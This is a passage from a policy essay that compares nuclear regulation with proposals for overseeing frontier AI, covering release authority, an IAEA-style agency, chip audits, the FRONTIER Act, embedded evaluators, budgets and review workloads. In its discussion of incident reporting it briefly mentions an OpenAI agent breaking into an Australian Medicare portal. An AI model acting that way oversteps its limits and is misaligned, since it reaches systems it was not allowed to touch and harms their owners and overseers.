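Atomic technology also got ahead of its regulators. In the 1960s utilities ordered reactors far larger than any then running, and the AEC licensed dozens before it had good test results on emergency cooling. But reactors stay in one place, and some American ones have run for more than 50 years. Officials who learned something new in 1979 could still require changes to plants from 1969.

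A frontier model may be out of date before a regulator has finished studying it. Even the 18 months that President Trump gave the NRC to decide on a new reactor would be far too long for AI. By the time the European Union could enforce its AI Act against general-purpose models, companies had replaced the models that legislators had in mind. Hatz suspects that the choice of historical comparison may also change faster than scholars can publish research on it.

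This is a good reason not to copy the NRC's long review of each design, but a weaker one against using resident inspectors, who observe a plant's daily operations without waiting for an application.

### Who decides on release

The president alone can order the launch of American nuclear weapons. Gibbons compares this sole authority with the position of people such as Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who decide when to release models that might harm millions of people. She recognises that a nuclear weapon kills within half an hour, while a model does harm later, when other people misuse it. She uses the analogy to warn against giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, polls find most Americans uncomfortable with sole authority, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person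 to agree.

Gibbons also quotes a *Foreign Affairs* article on the trouble with the analogy, in which two writers say that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to releasing a powerful, general tool that the public can use and improve. They are right about weapons, since no government has ever offered nuclear bombs for sale to the public.

The nearest atomic precedent for publishing a model's weights may be the publication of information. In August 1945 the Army released Smyth's account of how the government had made the bomb, and nobody could take it back. But officials had decided what Smyth could print, and his readers still had no fissile material. A company that publishes weights decides for itself what to release, and it supplies the working product. Selling access to a model is closer to starting a reactor, because the owner can switch it off, but a reactor's owner needs a licence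 before loading the fuel.

After the June shutdown, the heads of American AI companies had somewhat less freedom than Gibbons describes. But officials were improvising, whereas a president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons is already established in law.

### What "an IAEA for AI" borrows

In 2023, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues proposed an international agency for superintelligence, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, has made a similar proposal, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also pointed to the IAEA as an example. Such an agency would do a different job from Altman's proposed AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC licenses companies, whereas the IAEA deals with countries and cannot license a reactor or shut one down.

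Belfield makes one of the more detailed proposals for an International AI Agency. Like the IAEA, it would have two roles, sharing the benefits of AI and monitoring its safety. It would grow out of the national testing institutes, which would first test models together and agree on safeguards. Later the agency would check that countries followed the safeguards and try out inspections of data centres. In one of the monitoring methods he describes, an auditor sends a mathematical problem to a randomly chosen chip. If the chip does not return a solution in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

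To make countries cooperate with the agency, Belfield borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear energy. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would let a country import the most advanced chips only if the new agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Each chip would have a unique number in a registry, and auditors would carry out random checks that chips were where their owners said they were.

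The NPT does not require the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, to accept the inspections it imposes on its other members. Most of the leading AI companies are in those two countries, so an AI agency that closely copied the IAEA would have its weakest powers in the places that mattered most. A threat to withhold chips would also put little pressure on the United States, because American companies design most of the best ones.

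History also suggests that the order of events matters. RAND researchers whose work Hatz summarises think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946 because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only once both superpowers could destroy each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. A plan that let the current leader in AI keep its lead and inspect the rest would probably draw the same objection from China.

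In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026) considers a more limited bargain, in which the United States and China would tell each other about any training run above a certain size. Each could continue building but would have less reason to fear a surprise. As a warning, he cites 1963, when the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests and the Soviet Union offered three. Neither number came from seismologists; each government had to choose how much doubt it could accept, because inspections offered assurance but also chances to spy. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

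The same conflict would arise in a data centre, where the logs that prove a company is keeping to the agreement might also reveal how it trains its models. Better tools for analysing the logs would catch more cheating but also expose more secrets. Daley calls the nuclear analogy "methodological, not strategic". Arms control offers methods for weighing access against secrecy, but some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting that neither could win. A country that expected a lasting advantage from being first in AI would have little reason to warn its rival.

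In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Ankit Panda (2026) is more hopeful, and advises technical experts to start preparing now to verify an agreement, even if one seems politically unlikely. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast from the following month, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task and should come first. The IAEA's experience supports that order, because the agency draws on the staff and laboratories of national nuclear programmes. Few governments would have testers to lend to an international AI agency.

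## What oversight would require: people, access and legal powers

By December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models, though it had many designs to choose from. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the heads of the leading companies, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, now basically agree that outsiders should test frontier models before public release, and that an American-led body should be able to limit access to the most dangerous ones. They and their critics still disagree about who would employ the testers, what the testers could demand to see, who would pay, and who could order a company to stop.

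### The main proposals

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies would at first share their models with the new body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once its tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wanted the body running "before year-end". The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the White House was already reviewing a similar plan, which Bessent had helped to develop.

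A month earlier, Amodei had compared frontier models to airliners in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and recommended an agency like the FAA. The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would require large developers to test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator to review the developer's risk reports and publish the review.

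By the autumn, Amodei (2026) had gone further, proposing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies take in "embedded" evaluators who could see roughly what an employee sees. Anthropic has since begun working with some. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would let the government block risky training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The idea met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

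The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on 23 July. As introduced, before its November revisions, the bill would have the Commerce Department license private verifiers and require the largest developers to hire one. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In August one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

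Others want the government to do more of the work itself. Rasser proposes an AI security review agency created by law, with new emergency powers and protection against industry influence. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for an agency like the NRC. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing teams of federal examiners inside the leading companies, as the government already does at nuclear plants and large banks. NIST, the national laboratories and several other agencies would first have six months to write a common scale of AI hazards for the examiners to check against.

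Two more plans came from Congress in the autumn. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called for mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would combine safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks with an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

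Dean Ball's 2025 proposal for private governance gives the state the smallest role. The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers, and developers would choose whether to join. Those that joined would be protected from some lawsuits over what customers did with their models. The government would oversee the certifying bodies and could withdraw their authority.

The table compares the plans that are specific enough to set beside the NRC.

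| Design | Who employs the testers | Access | Who pays | Who can order a stop | Who reviews the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, for reactors | The government | By law, with inspectors on site | Mostly the companies, through fees | The commission | Federal courts |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with help from federal agencies and national laboratories | Voluntary, then a condition of release | Mostly the industry | The body, once its tests become compulsory | Not specified |
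| Anthropic's June framework | Independent evaluators, perhaps a government agency later | The most capable models and unredacted risk reports | Government money or a common industry fund | An agency, directly or by going to court | The courts |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Private verifiers with a federal licence | Unredacted records at any time, at the largest companies | The company under review | The commerce secretary | An administrative hearing, then federal courts |
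| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | The government | Full access to models and facilities | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

### Industry money and capture

Hassabis thinks that only industry can supply enough money to attract first-rate testers and buy the computing power they need. But a body funded by the companies might go easy on them. The Council on Foreign Relations compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when firms paid the agencies that rated their securities. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, but the public members can develop their own interests over time.

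Industry funding does not by itself rule out effective oversight. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is funded mostly by fees from the companies it regulates, but the fees are compulsory and Congress sets the budget. A body funded by contributions that companies could renegotiate would be much weaker. The three-author Council on Foreign Relations proposal would use only money from outside the industry to pay for deciding what "safe" means, but would let companies pay for shared testing equipment.

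The FRONTIER Act is weaker on this point than Hassabis's plan, because each developer would hire its own verifier. A verifier that wanted to keep the contract would have a reason to go easy on the developer. Boeing employees who acted for the FAA on the 737 MAX had a similar conflict of interest. To counter this, the bill would require verifiers to hold a federal licence and Congress's auditors to report each year on whether verifiers are still independent of the industry.

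Anthropic's framework has better remedies, which Congress could add to the bill. An agency would rate evaluators on the rigour of their published reasoning and could assign the highest-rated to companies at random in high-stakes cases. A common fund could pay the evaluators, and they might have to wait before taking a job at a company they had reviewed. Evaluators who do not depend on a company for their next contract have much less to gain from a favourable report.

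Some critics distrust these plans because of who wrote them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. In a September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen called for binding government standards because companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules". From the opposite direction, Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

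Amodei's stake in the outcome is a good reason to check his proposals closely, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. The June framework would apply only to developers with at least $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending, so it would cover Anthropic but not start-ups. The charge of self-interest would be stronger if the rules demanded something that only Anthropic could easily do.

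Rasser responds to the fear of capture by arguing that what happened in June was worse, because officials acted on one company's unchecked claim about another. This is a strong argument for having some permanent agency, but it doesn't help much in choosing a design, because a badly designed agency could repeat the same mistake.

### What the testers could see

All these designs would give outsiders more than they get now, when each company decides what to share, but they differ in the kind of access they offer. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers could see unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Anthropic's evaluators could also use the company's most capable models. The federal examiners would be the closest to the NRC's resident inspectors, because they could enter the buildings and test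 safeguards while engineers were still developing a model.

Inspectors who work inside a company can still miss trouble. Dozens of federal examiners worked at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when one trading unit lost more than $6 billion. Inspectors may also grow too friendly with the people they see every day, so the NRC moves its resident inspectors to a new site after at most seven years. AI examiners would probably need to move sooner because the companies' methods change so quickly.

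How a law defines a reportable incident matters as much as access. Anthropic's framework would require a company to report a loss of control within 15 days, but only if it caused death or injury. The FRONTIER Act lists loss of control as a reportable incident without that condition. Under the bill, OpenAI might therefore have had to report its agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal, depending on how officials interpreted "loss of control". It probably would not have had to under Anthropic's wording. The bill's wording is better because a regulator needs to hear about cases in which nobody was hurt. The NRC had such a case in its files before Three Mile Island and did not pass the warning on.

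Testers with this much access would hold secrets from every leading company. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that their organization would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and that some of its findings would be matters of national security. If it shared too little with the intelligence agencies, the country might first learn of a dangerous AI ability from an adversary. But the public and foreign governments would have little reason to believe its findings if it became part of those agencies.

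The usual answer is to publish conclusions and withhold methods. Anthropic would bar evaluators from revealing trade secrets or security matters but let them publish anything else, including complaints about how the company had treated them. The FRONTIER Act would make companies publish a redacted version of their yearly audit. Either rule would improve on current practice at the American testing centre, which has stopped publishing its reports on particular systems. Unless the law requires publication, officials can resume these reports and then quietly stop again.

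### Who can stop a company

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed emergency procedure. The commerce secretary could restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would last 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost the company $10 million a day for each violation.

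The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If the risk comes from a model's help with weapons, the model must also offer something that is not already publicly available. Lutnick would have struggled to meet that test in June if Anthropic was right that weaker public models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. He could still have issued a provisional order before examining the evidence, but he would have had to explain his reasons, and the order would have had an end date. The bill would also make this process the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on such grounds.

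It is less clear how a verifier should judge ordinary risks. Under the bill, a company's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that hopes to cure cancer could use that test to justify a very large risk. The AEC's licensing standard for reactors, "reasonable assurance" of safety, was also vague, but it did not provide for weighing the risk against the value of the electricity.

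The fear of politicisation is harder to answer than the fear of capture, because it concerns the people who would use the new powers. Officials were already quarrelling with Anthropic when they shut down its models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce would sign the orders and appoint the official who licenses the verifiers. A bipartisan commission whose members serve fixed terms would be more independent of the White House, though Trump's dismissal of an NRC commissioner in 2025 suggests that fixed terms now protect commissioners less than they used to.

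Anthropic's plan offers stronger protection against a hostile official. In one version, the agency could punish a company only by suing it, and only for one of four listed violations, such as a missing report or an independent finding of significant risk. The agency's own judgment that a model is dangerous would not be enough. This rule would have prevented the June shutdown, but it might also prevent a justified one. The agency would have no power to act if the government's own hackers found a danger that a competent evaluator had missed.

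Courts are the most useful safeguard in all of these plans, but Hassabis does not explain who would hear a company's appeal against his standards body. It could follow FINRA's rules, which let a stockbroker appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Congress also needs to avoid giving the same power to several officials. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a separate bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of catastrophic harm. A company could then face orders from two departments with different standards.

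Amodei's June plan would let the government stop a release, and in November he wanted it to be able to stop training as well. That makes sense, because the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was one OpenAI was using internally. The power to stop training would also avoid a problem with the AEC's two-stage licences, under which owners had spent most of their money before officials answered the hardest safety questions. But officials could not test a model before it was trained, so they would have to decide from the previous model's abilities, the planned computing power and the company's security. They would also need to know about the training run in advance. Under Biden's reporting rule, companies would have told them six months ahead.

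The states are the other check on Washington. The FRONTIER Act would stop them from imposing new duties on frontier developers in the areas it covers, and its sponsors are targeting the laws in California, New York and Illinois. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Anthropic would accept Congress overriding state rules only through a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. One national rule would be simpler for companies, but if a later administration chose not to enforce it, the states would have no rules of their own to fall back on.

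### Hiring the testers

These powers are of little use without people who can exercise them. The ordinary federal salary scale stopped at about $197,000 in 2026, roughly a third of the $555,000 salary OpenAI advertised in December 2025 for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on severe risks. The job also came with shares, which can be worth more than the salary.

Britain's institute has hired good people on salaries of no more than £145,000, so the government doesn't have to match what the companies pay. Some researchers will take less money for work they believe in. They are less likely to stay if they have too little computing power or if their findings aren't published. At about $250,000 a person, including benefits and office costs, the American centre's $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

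Congress exempted the AEC from the federal salary scale in 1946, and today it lets the SEC and the bank regulators set their own pay. Other agencies can ask permission to pay a small number of critical specialists about $250,000. Direct-hire authority lets agencies skip parts of the usual competitive hiring process, which saves months but doesn't raise salaries.

Federal agencies could also borrow experts. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, universities, state governments and some non-profit organisations can lend staff to a federal agency for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. The borrowed experts can keep their usual salaries. The Act does not cover company employees, which is probably an advantage in overseeing AI. Nuclear utilities could lend engineers to INPO because most of them did not compete with each other, whereas OpenAI would be unlikely to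 welcome an inspector on loan from Google, a direct competitor.

People who leave a company for good bring a smaller version of the same problem. Federal law bars officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own investments, so a former Anthropic researcher would have to sell any shares in the company or stay out of its reviews. If the agency reviewed only five companies, staying out of one would exclude the researcher from about a fifth of the work. A rule against returning to the industry too soon would protect the agency's independence but deter some good applicants.

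Contractor-operated laboratories could solve part of the pay problem. Their scientists work for the contractor, so the federal salary scale does not apply to them. The law limits the pay the government will reimburse for each person, but the limit is more than $600,000. The laboratories also have secure computers and many people with clearances. Specialists from the nuclear weapons programme have already tested Claude, and Hassabis would have his proposed standards body work with the laboratories.

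The national laboratories have two drawbacks. Most of their experts know about weapons, materials or biology, and fewer have trained a frontier model. The Department of Energy, which owns most of the laboratories, also has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under the Genesis Mission. A laboratory that depends on a company's models for its research may be reluctant to find fault with them. Congress could reduce that risk by giving a laboratory's testing group its own budget and letting it report directly to the regulator.

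### Money for each site or company

The NRC asked for $892.3 million for 2027, of which $460.7 million would go to its reactor safety programme. It supervises power reactors at about 55 sites, so the programme would get about $8.4 million a site. The whole budget comes to $16.2 million a site, but that overstates spending on reactor supervision because it also covers hospitals and factories that use radioactive material, fuel plants, nuclear waste and the review of new designs.

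If the American testing centre supervised five frontier companies, its $10 million would provide $2 million for each. The NRC spends about four times that amount per reactor site on the narrower measure, and about eight times on the broader one. With ten companies, the centre would have $1 million for each. These figures overstate what the centre could spend on supervision, because it also tests foreign models and works on standards.

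The centre would need between $42 million and $81 million a year to spend as much on each of five companies as the NRC spends on each site. The higher figure is about what Britain gives UK AISI. A reactor is a poor guide to how much work an AI company would take, since a site may run the same reactor for decades while a company may replace its best model several times a year. But the calculation shows that money is not the real obstacle. Even $81 million is about what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend on buildings and equipment in an hour.

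Embedded examiners would need a similar budget. At the same assumed $250,000 a person, a team of ten at each of five companies would cost about $12.5 million a year, more than the centre's total funding.

### Thirty-day reviews

Companies fear that reviews would hold up their models. To estimate the testers' workload, suppose one company releases four models at even intervals, with the first and last seven weeks apart, and each needs a 30-day review. A new model would arrive about every 16 days, so the testers would have about two of the company's models under review at any time.

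Five companies working at that pace would have about nine models under review at once. At half the pace, they would have four or five. In the spring of 2026, by Frazier and Rozenshtein's count, companies had released six models in three months. At that rate, about two models would be under review at a time, or six under the 90-day window in the order that Trump declined to sign in May.

If each review needs ten full-time testers, the work would require an average of about 20 people at the spring rate and about 90 for five fast companies. A centre with 40 people could handle the spring rate but not five fast companies. Peaks would be higher, because rival companies often release models within days of each other. A company that changed its model during a review might also have to restart part of the review.

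Regulators could shorten the queue without lowering the standard. A model that differs little from its predecessor might need only the tests that the change could affect, and a quick screening test could identify the models that need a full month of review. Embedded examiners would help most, since they could start work during training. Reviews would also cause less delay if they ran at the same time as the company's own safety tests. The government would then need enough staff to handle nine models at once, but nobody would have to wait nine months.

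A more serious objection is that nobody yet knows how to do some of the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on one set of federal proposals in June, warned that the most important requirements relied on methods that "do not yet exist", including ways to measure loss of control, and expected that building them would take years. A mandatory test that measures the wrong thing could also give the public false confidence.

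Hassabis and Anthropic would both address this by starting gradually. Hassabis would make the tests compulsory only after they had worked on a voluntary basis, and Anthropic would let evaluators give an outside opinion now while the government developed standards for them. That seems right for blocking a release based on a test score. But the case for delaying incident reports, hiring or access to the models is weak, because people can develop better tests only if they can study the models. The AEC's regulators lacked that kind of access to the emergency cooling experiments.

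### A joint committee for AI

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In 1950, a bill on atomic energy would have gone only to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE). Some people now want a similar committee for AI, so that a few members of Congress would learn the subject well and keep working on it.

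Congress tried something milder in 2024, when the House set up a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act. The task force could not send bills to the House floor, and it ended after publishing a long report that December. A new select committee without power over legislation would probably have about as much influence.

The JCAE controlled every bill on its subject, employed its own experts, and had a legal right to know what the AEC was doing. Lawmakers could copy the expert staff most easily, though Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and would have to compete with AI companies for experts. Control of every bill would be the hardest to copy, because AI already concerns the committees on banking, health, labour and defence, whereas atomic energy had almost no commercial uses in 1946. A joint committee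 could more realistically oversee only the safety and security of frontier models and leave the uses of AI to existing committees.

Congress would also learn less from a right to information than it did in the atomic age. The AEC had to keep the JCAE "fully and currently informed", and it could tell the committee nearly everything because it owned the bombs and the plants. An AI agency could pass on only what it had learned from the companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive a copy of each emergency order and a report every six months on how officials had used the power. That would help lawmakers judge an order after it was issued, but they would not hear about a dangerous model that the secretary had decided not to act against.

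The JCAE's members came to want reactors built quickly, and other committees could not see the data they needed to challenge them. A committee on AI would face heavy lobbying from companies far richer than the reactor makers of the 1950s. Rotating its members would make it harder for them to grow close to the industry, though it would leave the committee less experienced. Letting other committees read its classified reports would be a stronger safeguard, because their members could then notice if it had stopped asking difficult questions.
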